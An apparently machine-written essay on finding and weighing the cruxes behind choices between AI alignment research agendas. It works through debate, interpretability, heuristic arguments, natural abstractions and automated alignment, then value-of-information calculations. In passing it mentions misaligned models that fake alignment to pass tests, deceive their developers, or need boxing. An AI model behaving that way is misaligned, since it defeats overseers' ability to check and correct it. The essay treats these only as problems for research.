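# Using cruxes to compare AI alignment research agendas

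## What a crux is, and why the choice of a research agenda depends on some

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Its researchers work on a number of research agendas, which are sets of problems and methods that people pursue together because they expect them to help make advanced AI safe. One agenda is to study the inner workings of neural networks to learn how they compute. Another is to train AI systems to criticise each other's answers. Researchers have limited time and funders have limited money, so both have to choose between agendas.

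A crux is a belief that such a choice turns on: if the person came to think the belief false, the choice would change.

The stock example of a crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit known for its workshops on reasoning. A man thinks that middle school students should wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If he would change his mind on learning that students in uniform judge one another by shoes and phones instead, then his belief that uniforms reduce judgments about class is his crux.

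He probably has other things to say for uniforms, and most of them will not be cruxes. He thinks they save parents money, but if a survey showed that they cost more, he would be a little less sure and still vote the same way, so the saving is only a supporting reason. He and his opponents both assume that the school will still be open next year. If it closed, none of the options would matter, so this is a background assumption that they all share. He also likes the look of a blazer. A taste like that can decide a vote, but evidence about uniforms can't refute it because it isn't true or false.

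Reasons for choosing an alignment agenda can be sorted the same way. Consider a researcher who develops a method for training today's neural networks to answer honestly because she expects networks of roughly this kind, made larger and trained for longer, to become very capable AI. (Alignment researchers call AI that arrives this way "prosaic" because it needs no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.) If she became convinced that the first very capable systems would have a quite different design, she would work on something else, so her expectation about scaling is a crux. The low cost of her experiments is a supporting reason, and her preference for writing code over proving theorems is a taste.

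But when she imagines the different design in more detail, she might notice that its builders would probably reuse many present techniques, so she would carry on with her method anyway. Her crux is then whether the method carries over, not scaling. People often misidentify their own cruxes, because the reason that comes to mind first, or sounds best in a grant application, may not be the one their decision depends on. CFAR describes how this wastes time in conversation, when somebody spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed the listener's mind.

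Whether a belief is a crux also depends on which decision is at stake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's agenda: the current way of building AI will continue, AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, the timeline is uncertain, improvement may accelerate, and progress will be approximately continuous, without large sudden jumps. Almost every alignment agenda relies on the second assumption, so it doesn't help someone choose between agendas, though it could be a crux for someone deciding whether to enter the field at all. Google DeepMind uses the assumption of continuity to justify concentrating on risks that researchers can tackle with current or near-future capabilities, so a reader who expects sudden jumps has a reason to prefer another plan. A list of assumptions is a good place to look for cruxes, but the reader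 still has to ask what would change if each assumption were dropped.

Some decisions have no single crux. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes a decision that rests on two beliefs and would change only if someone gave up both. A funder might back research on the inner workings of networks because it could expose models that fake good behaviour, and also because it could help people check a model's explanations. Either use would be enough for her. Tested separately, each belief looks like a mere supporting reason, but she would stop backing the research if she gave up both. CFAR also allows for more complicated cases, such as a decision that any five of eight beliefs would be enough to support. Since people hold most beliefs of this sort with some probability, a stricter test is whether a realistic change in that probability would change the decision.

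The term comes from "double crux", a conversation technique that CFAR's instructors taught, in which two people who disagree look for one proposition that is a crux for both of them, in opposite directions. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, brought the technique to LessWrong, a web forum where a good deal of alignment research also appears. CFAR's copy of the text credits Julia Galef, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and others with experiments on the technique, and lists existential risk among the subjects it might help with. The version for CFAR's handbook, also by Sabien and titled *Double Crux*, mentions a separate preparatory class on the skill of finding one's own cruxes, which Eli Tyre did most to develop. By 2020, the term was also used for one person's cruxes alone, as in the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's post "My personal cruxes for working on AI safety".

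### Believing in an agenda and choosing to work on it

A researcher can reasonably work on an agenda that she thinks probably won't succeed. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan explained why in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, which distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing it means working on it by stating it more precisely, applying it to new cases, and drawing out and testing its consequences.

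Laudan's best-known case is Copernicus. Replying to critics in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), he argued that the early Copernicans were rational to work on the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but that it would have been unreasonable to accept it on sixteenth-century evidence. He said much the same of continental drift in the 1930s. The later success of these theories does not show that people should have believed them from the start. For most of the nineteenth century, as Whitt describes in *Theory Pursuit*, many chemists likewise said they were willing to use Dalton's atomic theory in their research but reluctant to accept it.

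Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theories that have solved the most problems, but that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is currently solving them fastest, whether or not its theories are likely to be true. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Lecture 14* (2020) compares these two measures to distance covered and speed. A scientist can therefore accept the mainstream view and spend her career on a marginal one.

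Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, objected to the speed rule with the young field of cognitive science in mind. *What Should We Do in Science?* sets out a more general difficulty, which is that a new research programme cannot have had much success before anyone has developed it, and most people want some new programmes to get started. Alignment adds another difficulty, because an agenda may quickly solve problems about current models when the problem it exists to solve concerns later ones, and then its speed may not matter.

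*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) offers a more useful rule for this purpose. It treats pursuit as an investment under uncertainty, in which researchers weigh what they could learn from a project, and how likely they are to learn it, against the resources it requires. Under this rule, a researcher can reasonably pursue an agenda they expect to fail. For example, if one agenda has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units, and another requiring the same resources has a 50% chance of a result worth 6, the first has an expected gain of 5 and the second of 3, so the first is the better choice.

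Failure can be valuable too. Duerr and Fischer's example is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or excluded it. Work on aligning present-day networks is somewhat similar, because a convincing demonstration that they cannot be aligned would be extremely important. It would strengthen the case for coordination between AI developers and for building AI some other way.

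"This agenda will succeed" and "this agenda deserves my next two years" are separate conclusions with different cruxes. If almost nobody else is working on an idea, that may be decisive for whether to work on it, but it has no bearing on whether the idea will succeed. A critic who shows that an agenda will probably fail has not yet given its supporters a reason to stop, because they may already have believed that.

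The risk is that any agenda could be defended as "worth pursuing". Laudan was untroubled by this and wrote that the distinction was designed to let him have his cake and eat it. The cost-benefit version is stricter. It requires anyone who defends an agenda as a long shot to say how likely it is to succeed, what the payoff would be and what else the same people could be doing, and each of those answers can be wrong.

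### Why alignment needs this more than most fields

In many sciences, researchers can leave such beliefs unstated because experiments reveal their mistakes. Alignment researchers get less of this feedback. Google DeepMind wrote its 2025 plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the models available for experiments at the time were weaker than that. Researchers can use experiments on these models to draw conclusions about the stronger system only if they hold some belief about how the two are related, such as that a training method that works at one scale will keep working at the next.

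Waiting for the later system is a poor option when the possible harm is severe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. But early research on future problems may produce safeguards that later prove infeasible or unnecessary. Choosing an agenda therefore means relying on uncertain assumptions about how AI will develop, even if they are unstated.

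Even once the system exists, success might be hard to recognize. Google DeepMind gives the example of a person judging a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Someone who plays worse than the program often cannot tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder. Overseers could have the same trouble judging a capable model's code or advice. Worse, a misaligned model might try to appear aligned, in which case it would produce good test results just as an aligned model would.

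Alignment researchers also disagree about what the problem is. They work from different threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. In an early survey, AI researchers rated five of these about equally plausible on average, but individual opinions were often polarised. Two people with different threat models can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about which agenda to fund.

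### Five agendas

Five lines of work are useful as examples, because they ask their supporters to believe such different things.

Debate is a method for overseeing AI systems that know more than their judge. Developers would train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's answers, giving each a strong incentive to expose even subtle errors in the other's. Debate is meant to break down a question too hard for a person to judge directly into questions a person can judge. Google DeepMind, which includes this kind of oversight in its agenda, concedes that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions.

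Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. If it worked well enough, researchers could use it to check whether a model that passes its tests is only pretending, or whether a model's explanation of an answer matches how it reached that answer. In April 2025 Google DeepMind judged the field too young to have enabled such applications, and argued for continued investment in the basic science.

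The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leading OpenAI's alignment team, does theoretical work on what it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is looser than a proof. It gives a best estimate of how a network will behave, which later considerations can overturn. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* describe the project as a new proof system that could solve alignment by explaining a model's behaviour. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is very sceptical of this approach, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and rough intuition, and alignment will probably go the same way. This expectation about alignment is a candidate crux, and such cruxes are stated openly less often than they should be.

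The researcher John Wentworth started the natural abstractions agenda. It is based on the hypothesis that many different minds learning about the same world will settle on many of the same categories, such as "tree", because those categories summarise what is useful to know about things at a distance. If so, human concepts should have recognisable counterparts inside an AI system, and people could use those counterparts to specify what they want the system to do.

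The last agenda is to have AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI made this its focus in 2022. Google DeepMind agrees that researchers should automate the work where they can, but as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main goal. Anyone who makes it the main goal has to believe that AI systems will become good enough at the research, and trustworthy enough for people to rely on their results, before they become too dangerous to use.

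## Finding the beliefs an agenda depends on

An agenda that leaves alignment research to AI systems clearly depends on the belief that those systems can do it. Other agendas depend on beliefs that nobody has written down, often about what happens after the research succeeds. To find these beliefs, it helps to start with the agenda's route to impact, which is the chain of steps by which its supporters expect a research result to reduce harm from AI.

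### The procedure

Finding the beliefs an agenda depends on starts with writing out every step from the research result to the reduced harm. Researchers tend to write down only the steps they work on. For example, some proposals would keep a powerful AI in a sealed "box" with only a few channels to the outside. To make the rest of the world safer, someone must also get something useful out through those channels, which a tighter seal makes harder. An engineer can write at length about the seal without mentioning that step.

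Or take an interpretability researcher who wants to detect deception. Her route might look like this:

1. Researchers learn to tell from a network's internal activity when it is deceiving people.
2. The method still works on much more capable networks.
3. Developers run it on their models before release.
4. When it raises an alarm, they hold the model back.
5. No other developer releases something just as dangerous in the meantime.

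The researcher should then put a question mark next to each step she has no argument for. She can probably say plenty about detecting deception in today's networks, but nothing about what a rival company would do. If her only reason for believing a step is that people she respects believe it, she should write that down too, so she knows she is relying on their judgment.

John Wentworth's route for the natural abstractions agenda has an obvious gap of this kind. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he hopes to clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction for interpretability to work reliably. People would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's own search towards it. The next line is an ellipsis, and the last is "Profit!" The ending is a joke, but a reader following the procedure would ask what the ellipsis leaves out: who redirects the search,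 in whose AI, and what happens with everybody else's.

The next task is to suppose that each step is false, one at a time, and ask whether the decision would change, and to what. How likely a step is to be true matters later, but it doesn't determine whether the step is a crux. If the interpretability researcher's method could never work on more capable networks, she might move to debate, which would make that step a crux. If developers would ignore the alarms, she might continue her interpretability work and publish her results so that governments could act on them. In that case, the step would affect how she works but wouldn't be a crux for her choice of agenda.

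A researcher who answers "I'd do something else" has to say what she would do instead before she can tell whether it is better than continuing with a weakened plan.

Wentworth's case also shows why finding a crux requires asking whether a belief affects the decision about what to research. He writes that he considers many possible plans and works on the obstacles most of them share, rather than trying to make his preferred sequence of events happen. If so, he could give up on redirecting an AI's search and carry on with the same research. His crux is closer to "most workable plans get stuck on abstraction", which isn't a step in his preferred sequence.

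### Kinds of crux

Sorting the finds into kinds is useful mainly because an empty category suggests that a crux is missing. The cruxes behind alignment agendas are mostly of these kinds:

- How AI will develop, including when very capable systems arrive, what design they have and how suddenly they improve.
- The threat model. Detecting deception is worth much less to someone who mainly fears misuse by people.
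- Whether the method can work, both now and on the systems it is ultimately for.
- Whether developers would adopt it, given what it costs them in money and delay.
- What others already do. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time people work on that agenda, so one newcomer would be a noticeable addition.
- Personal fit, meaning what this researcher is unusually good or bad at.

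Technical researchers usually have a lot to say about whether a method can work and little about whether developers would adopt it. These kinds of belief also call for different evidence. An experiment can show that a method works on a present-day model, but finding out whether developers would adopt it requires talking to them. Personal fit can decide which agenda a researcher chooses while being irrelevant to a funder choosing between teams.

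### Shlegeris's five cruxes

In January 2020, Buck Shlegeris gave a talk to the Stanford Effective Altruism club about why he worked on AI safety. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does alignment research. He said he was giving the argument that persuaded him, not the one that should persuade his audience. He put a probability on each part of the argument.

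He was about 95% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the kinds of intellectual work people do, would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like ours. He meant that it would be silly to make concrete plans for the period after it. His main caveat was the cost of running it. An AGI that cost $500,000 an hour would change very little, while one that cost $10 an hour would change a great deal.

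He gave a 60% chance that AGI was plausible within 50 years and would be the next development of that size. He also passed the test of saying what would change if he believed otherwise. If he had thought that people would scan human brains and run them on computers first, he would have made AI safety a lower priority. If AGI were certainly more than 50 years off, he would have rethought his life plans.

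His third belief, which he held at 70%, was that people can do good by thinking about AGI in advance. He argued against it by noting that nobody needs to campaign for enough food on a spaceship to Mars, because the astronauts don't want to starve. He also couldn't name anyone who had usefully solved a technical problem twenty years early. In the belief's favor, he pointed out that people couldn't yet solve even easier versions of the problem, such as how to do something safe and useful with an infinitely fast computer, and that designers of secure software do much better if they think about security from the start.

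A student then objected that none of this helps unless developers use the solutions. Shlegeris made it his fourth crux that they would, and gave this 70% as well. If an aligned system cost only 10% more, and someone could understand the case for it in a day, he thought developers would probably build it. He was much more worried about a system that cost ten times as much or took three more years.

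The last belief was that his own research was the useful kind. He gave this a 50% probability, and he couldn't explain it in detail because MIRI did not disclose all of its research.

Multiplying the five gives about 14%. Shlegeris noted afterwards that this was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for his work. The product is rough because he thought of the value of early research as a weight (how much less it is worth than later research), not really as a probability. But a gap like this is worth investigating, since the chain may be missing some of the reasons for the choice.

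When an audience member asked whether MIRI chose its research by looking for cruxes, Shlegeris said no. He used cruxes to decide whether to do a different job altogether, and mostly trusted Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, to choose the technical problems. He had earlier chosen MIRI over working for Paul Christiano, partly because MIRI wanted people who were good at functional programming and type theory, while Christiano needed machine learning skills that Shlegeris lacked. He also considered that two of the three people he thought much smarter than himself were at MIRI.

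By 2020 he had moved towards Christiano's view in many ways, but he stayed where he was because of personal fit. His five beliefs are therefore good candidates for cruxes about working on AI safety, but his choice of agenda depended on fit and on whom to trust. Arguing about when AGI will arrive would not have changed that choice.

### When a second route removes a crux

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that only the first two beliefs, that AGI would be a big deal and that it might come fairly soon, would be cruxes for him. In Shlegeris's chain, research helps by solving the technical problem of alignment. Shah also valued it for training people who could work on the problem later, when they know more about what powerful AI looks like. He thought it could also give safety researchers enough credibility for developers to listen to them, and inform strategy, for example by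 showing which systems are risky so people are less likely to build them.

Shah could give up the belief that today's research will solve the technical problem and still want people to do it. He may have been a little generous about the quality of the work, since bad research trains people badly and earns no credibility. But good research can train people well and earn credibility even if it turns out to address the wrong problem. His other reasons for supporting the research would not hold if AGI never mattered or was centuries away, so those two beliefs remained cruxes. A belief stops being a crux and becomes a supporting reason only if another argument for the same conclusion works without it.

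Suppose the interpretability researcher gives each of her five steps a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier ones hold. The whole route then works with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. Suppose also that full success is worth 1 and her best alternative is worth 0.08. If any of the five steps is false, her route is worth nothing and she should switch, so all five are cruxes.

Now suppose her work also trains people, and that this adds 0.10 whether or not the five steps are true. Her agenda is then worth 0.268. If one step is false, it is still worth 0.10, which is more than 0.08, so her decision doesn't change and none of the five steps is a crux any more.

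That conclusion depends on 0.10 being larger than 0.08, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely. If the training were worth 0.06, all five steps would be cruxes again. A step can also change the decision without being completely false, because its probability only has to fall below the decision threshold, the point at which the two options are worth the same.

If one of the five steps is false, she would still work on the agenda, but she should probably choose different projects, because she would now be doing interpretability research in order to train people. She might take on more junior colleagues and prefer problems that teach general skills.

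### Finding the cruxes in someone else's agenda

Outsiders can do much of the work of finding the beliefs an agenda depends on when its author hasn't. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth had developed it over many posts, in which readers could easily mistake a conjecture or an intuition for a proven result. The reviewers discussed their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft.

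"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" breaks the "natural abstraction hypothesis" into nine claims. One is the background claim that the world allows good short summaries. Four are about minds: that most learning systems draw their concepts from the same set, that the concepts in this set are fairly distinct, that any general enough system can learn them, and that humans and machine learning models both use them.

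The other four claims are about mathematics. One is that natural concepts are built from redundant information, which many parts of a system carry separately. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to work out how fast the gear is turning, but a distant patch doesn't reveal the velocity of a particular atom. The reviewers separated this claim from three others, about how to define redundancy formally, how rare redundant information is, and why noise and chaos destroy other information.

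The split matters because someone could accept all the claims about minds but reject the mathematics. That person would find the hypothesis exciting but have no reason to fund this theory.

Chan, Lang and Jenner then checked what Wentworth had proved by writing out full proofs of two of his theorems. The first, the telephone theorem, is that when information passes along a chain in which each link depends only on the one before, it is either preserved perfectly or lost completely in the long run. The second is roughly that if a loosely connected system has a short summary, most of its parts follow a simple statistical form. Wentworth had hoped to connect the second theorem to redundant information, but his proof of the connection failed. He told the reviewers he thought there was an 80% chance that the claimed connection was false.

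Neither theorem shows that different minds will learn the same concepts, that the concepts are distinct, or that the summaries are short, though Wentworth had called the last claim "basically proven". The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis.

They also had doubts about the definitions. Encryption preserves all the information in a message while making it unreadable, so two minds could hold the same information and still be unable to translate each other's concepts. Redundancy can also depend on how a system is described. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of one reveals which side the other is on. That redundancy disappears if the pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The telephone theorem is also about infinite distance,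 but a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it and not to anyone in another galaxy.

Wentworth agreed with much of this. He was already working on the encoding problem and on finite distances, and he admitted that he had been overexcited about short summaries. He disagreed about the choice of description because he thought the fact that physical causes act locally strongly favoured one way of dividing up the world. One reviewer replied that physicists routinely use centres of mass.

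Wentworth and the reviewers disagreed most usefully about experiments. Wentworth had run some small ones on networks trained to read handwritten digits, but he thought that for the details still unresolved, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. The reviewers thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress, without his theory, on whether networks learn the same concepts. So "the theory has to come before the experiments" looks like a crux. Someone who decided it was false could still believe firmly in natural abstractions and go to work in empirical interpretability.

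Whether the hypothesis is true is less of a crux than it seems. The reviewers described four ways the agenda could help with alignment, and one was finding out whether AI systems share human concepts. The answer is useful either way, because if they don't, researchers should put more effort into making them use human concepts. Wentworth's hope of finding a target among an AI's concepts, however, does require the AI to share human concepts.

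### What has happened since the review

In more recent theoretical work, *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) studied when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything some parts of the world reveal about each other, and that an observer can recover from the separate parts. They showed that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. Wentworth has said that natural latents basically solved his earlier trouble with approximation.

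This answers part of the 2023 review and narrows the gap the reviewers found between the theorems and actual minds, but does not close it. The agents still have to work out which words go with which latents, and the paper presents as an intuitive expectation the claim that limited or robust reasoners will tend to use natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a natural latent with some randomness in it exists, a deterministic one also exists, to about the same degree of approximation. They offered a bounty and then announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how outsiders found counterexamples to one step of that proof and then failed to prove the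 conjecture themselves, though their numerical evidence suggested that it was true. A new proof appeared in August 2026 and deserves the same scrutiny, since the first had also looked finished.

Most of the new experimental evidence comes from outside the agenda. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on a shared internal representation of the world as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged it on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their work to mean that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It found that vision and language models agree on how items relate to one another,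 even after calibration, and generally agree more as they get larger. The agreement was much weaker under stricter geometric measures.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the most difficult result for anyone who hopes to find human values inside a model. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they converged mostly in the layers that process the input, rather than in the computations that turn it into a decision. Untrained networks were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard measure of similarity, so a high score can come from shared design rather than from learning about the same world.

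These results make it more plausible that models share some structure, but less plausible that they use it in the same way. They also concern how similar models are to each other, while Wentworth's approach depends on models being similar to people.

Checking the nine claims against the list of kinds shows that none of them is about time. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. The 2025 update of *The Plan* says that if very capable AI arrives soon, they will have to hand some of the work to AI systems, but human understanding will probably remain the bottleneck because people must be able to tell real progress from slop. For someone who expects such AI within a few years, the schedule may well be a bigger crux than anything in the mathematics.

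### How the search goes wrong

A common mistake is to list premises that nobody disputes. The premise that "the world allows good short summaries" belongs in a complete statement of the natural abstractions agenda, but the reviewers called some version of it uncontentious. A quick check is to name an alignment researcher who rejects the premise and say what they work on instead.

Another easy mistake is to stop at the first plausible crux. In the discussion of Shlegeris's talk, one commenter traced his disagreement to timelines, because he doubted that AGI was coming soon. But he argued that people in 2010 could have said little to help align the systems of 2020, and that safety engineering depends on small details nobody knows until the design exists. Another commenter pointed out that these were mostly reasons to doubt the value of thinking ahead. To change this second commenter's mind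 with timelines alone, somebody would have had to argue for something like a less than 10% chance of transformative AI within 50 years. The first commenter had read "plausibly soonish" as "by default within a few decades". The two could have argued about dates for a long time without changing either person's decision.

The hardest mistake to catch is inventing reasons for an agenda after choosing it. Second routes, such as training people, are especially suspect because almost any research trains somebody. The best check is whether the reason has ever affected a decision. A researcher who says she values her agenda for training people should be able to point to a project she chose, or turned down, because of what her junior colleagues would learn from it. Vague future benefits are even worse. According to the reviewers, Wentworth was partly motivated by the idea that more connections between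 abstraction and alignment might appear later. He may be right, but because those connections are unnamed, nobody can suppose one is false and see what changes.

Assigning probabilities doesn't prevent this, since anyone can raise a few of them until the product matches how confident they feel. Shlegeris published his product, 14%, and said it didn't match how confident he felt.

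## Working out which beliefs matter most to the decision

The belief a researcher is least certain about may barely affect her choice, so Shlegeris's five probabilities alone don't show which of his beliefs he should examine first. To rank her cruxes, a researcher also has to estimate how good each option would be if the belief were true, and how good it would be if the belief were false.

### The formal test

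A belief is a crux for a choice if the best option depends on whether the belief is true.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two agendas for the next two years. Agenda A would develop a way to detect deception in today's models. Let c be the belief that this method will still work on much more capable models. If c is true, A is worth 10 units of whatever she wants from her research. If c is false, A is worth 1, because she will learn a little about why the method fails. Agenda B is worth 4 either way. She should choose A if c is true and B if it is false, so c is a crux.

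If B were worth only 0.5, she should choose A even if c were false, so c would not be a crux.

She doesn't know whether c is true, so she gives it a probability p. On average, A is worth 10p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 9p. That equals B's value of 4 when p is 1/3, so 1/3 is her decision threshold. She should choose A if p is above 1/3 and B if it is below. At p = 0.5, A is worth 5.5, so she chooses A.

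The test identifies which beliefs are cruxes, but it doesn't rank them. Even if she were 99% sure of c, c would still pass, though she would be unlikely to learn anything that changed her choice.

### What an answer is worth to the decision

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard considered a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked how much the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer is its expected profit if it learns that bid before making its own, minus its expected profit from the best bid it can make without knowing. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information.

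The same calculation works for the researcher. Suppose that at p = 0.5 someone could tell her for certain whether c is true. Half the time c would be true, and she would choose A and get 10. The other half she would choose B and get 4. Her average would be 7, which is 1.5 more than the 5.5 she expects now, so perfect information about c is worth 1.5. All of that gain comes from the case where c is false, because she would otherwise have spent two years on A.

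Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose an experiment on the largest available model gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether c is true or false. A positive result would raise her probability to 0.8 and make A worth 8.2. A negative result would lower it to 0.2 and make A worth only 2.8, so she would switch to B and get 4. The two results are equally likely, so her average is 6.1, which is 0.6 more than she would expect without the experiment.

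An experiment that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to her. After a negative result her probability would be 0.4, which is still above 1/3, and A would still be worth 4.6, so she would choose A whatever the result. She would learn slightly more about c, about 0.03 bits (one bit is what a person learns from a fair coin toss), but her decision would be the same. University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, gives the general rule that information is worth zero if it leaves the decision the same, and that imperfect information is never worth more than perfect information. For this researcher, an experiment has to be right more than two thirds of the time to be worth anything, because otherwise a negative result can't take her probability below the threshold.

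A colleague might put the same values on the agendas but give c a probability of 0.35. He would also choose A, but only narrowly. A negative result from the 60% experiment would lower his probability to about 0.26 and he would switch to B, so the experiment is worth about 0.33 to him. Perfect information is worth most to somebody exactly at the threshold, where it adds 2, compared with 0.03 for somebody 99% sure of c.

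On these figures, the 80% experiment is worth running if it takes less than about a tenth of the researcher's two years, or a little over two months, assuming her output is proportional to the time she has left. Someone already working on A would also have to account for what they would lose by switching.

When a decision has more than one crux, the values of learning about each can't simply be added together. Suppose B's value of 4 is an average, with B worth 6 if another team shares its data and 2 if it doesn't, and the researcher thinks these are equally likely whether or not c is true. The data sharing is then also a crux, because 6 is more than the 5.5 she expects from A. Learning about it would be worth 0.25, a sixth of the value of learning about c. But once she knows whether c is true, the data sharing no longer matters, because A is worth more than B if c is true (10) and less if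 c is false (1), whether or not the other team shares its data. She should therefore rank her remaining cruxes again after each answer.

Two answers can also be worth more together than separately. For example, if a funder would drop interpretability only if both her reasons for it failed, learning that one had failed would not be enough to change her decision.

### How far an answer changes a belief

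Forecasting researchers use "value of information" differently, to mean how much a person should expect an answer to change her belief about some larger question. This measure doesn't require anyone to put a value on a research agenda, or even to have a decision in mind. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used it in *Conditional Trees* (2024) to look for informative questions about AI risk.

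The calculation starts with an "ultimate question", U. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.20 to U, that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Here c is an event, that investigators trace a costly accident before 2030 to an AI system that deceived its developers. She gives c a probability of 0.30 and says that if it happened, she would raise her probability of U to 0.40. Her probability of U if c doesn't happen follows from these three numbers, because the two possibilities have to average out to 0.20:

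P(U | not c) = (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70 ≈ 0.114

FRI measures the size of each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When a belief in a yes-or-no question moves from x to y, the divergence is:

y ln(y/x) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x))

A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If y is the right probability, the divergence is how many points the forecaster should expect to lose by continuing to announce x instead of y.

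In the example, the divergence is 0.105 nats for a move from 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.026 nats for a move from 0.20 to 0.114. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The forecaster gives the first move a 30% chance and the second a 70% chance, so the expected divergence is about 0.050 nats.

That number is hard to interpret on its own, so FRI divides it by the entropy of the forecaster's current belief, which measures how uncertain she is about U. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. It is also the maximum value a question can have, because an answer that settled U would remove all her uncertainty. At a probability of 0.20 the entropy is about 0.500 nats, so the question about the accident has 9.9% of the maximum value. The forecaster therefore expects the answer to remove about a tenth of her uncertainty about the catastrophe.

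Dividing by the entropy also makes it easier to compare people who start from very different beliefs. Someone who gives U a one-in-a-million chance has almost no uncertainty to remove, so the value of any question, measured in nats, would be close to zero for them.

The tenth is an average over both answers. If the accident did happen, the forecaster would become more uncertain about U, because 0.40 is closer to even odds than 0.20. McCaslin and colleagues state in a technical footnote that, after a yes, the divergence equals the fall in entropy. The two are equal only when averaged over both answers, but this slip doesn't affect their scores.

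### Why the two measures can rank questions differently

The two measures agree for one unusual decision, in which a forecaster chooses what probability to announce and is paid by the logarithmic score. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on LessWrong, finds that her expected earnings rise in exact proportion to her information. She can adjust her announcement by any amount, so any change in her belief earns her something. The researcher can only choose A or B, so she gains nothing from a change in belief that leaves her on the same side of the threshold.

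As a result, a question that provides more information can be less useful. At p = 0.5, the 60% experiment provides 0.029 bits and is worth nothing. The researcher could instead ask an expert to check the theory behind her method. There is a 2% chance that the expert finds a flaw proving that c is false. Otherwise, her probability rises slightly, to 0.51. This check provides 0.020 bits. But if the expert finds a flaw, the researcher gets 4 from B rather than 1 from A, so the decision measure values the check at 0.06 and ranks it above the experiment, even though the belief measure ranks it below.

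The measures also differ on who should be most interested in settling c. An answer removes the most uncertainty for someone who gives c a 50% probability, but it is worth the most to someone whose probability is at the decision threshold, which is 1/3 in this example.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CruxBench* that the usual measures of belief change are not interchangeable. Some use only the ratio between the probability of seeing an answer if U is true and the probability of seeing it if U is false. These measures can give a high score to a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen. The FRI measure would give such an event a lower score.

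The larger difficulty for a researcher choosing an agenda is selecting U. To rank her own cruxes with the belief measure, she needs a U that her choice depends on, such as whether detectors built for today's models will work on the first very dangerous ones. If U is extinction, the question of whether a disaster will kill a million people would score well, because such a disaster would make most forecasters much more worried about extinction. But the disaster might make agendas A and B more valuable by the same proportion, which would give her no reason to switch.

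### The Conditional Trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, and 21 were experts on AI or existential risk. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would raise this probability a lot, usually one for each of three successive dates. The result was a "conditional tree", a diagram that branches at each event and shows how the risk of extinction changes along each branch.

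A separate team of writers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated all of them, spending about a minute on each. FRI chose a small set for a longer survey, in which the same forecasters were to spend about 20 minutes per question. In the end, the forecasters gave careful ratings to 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

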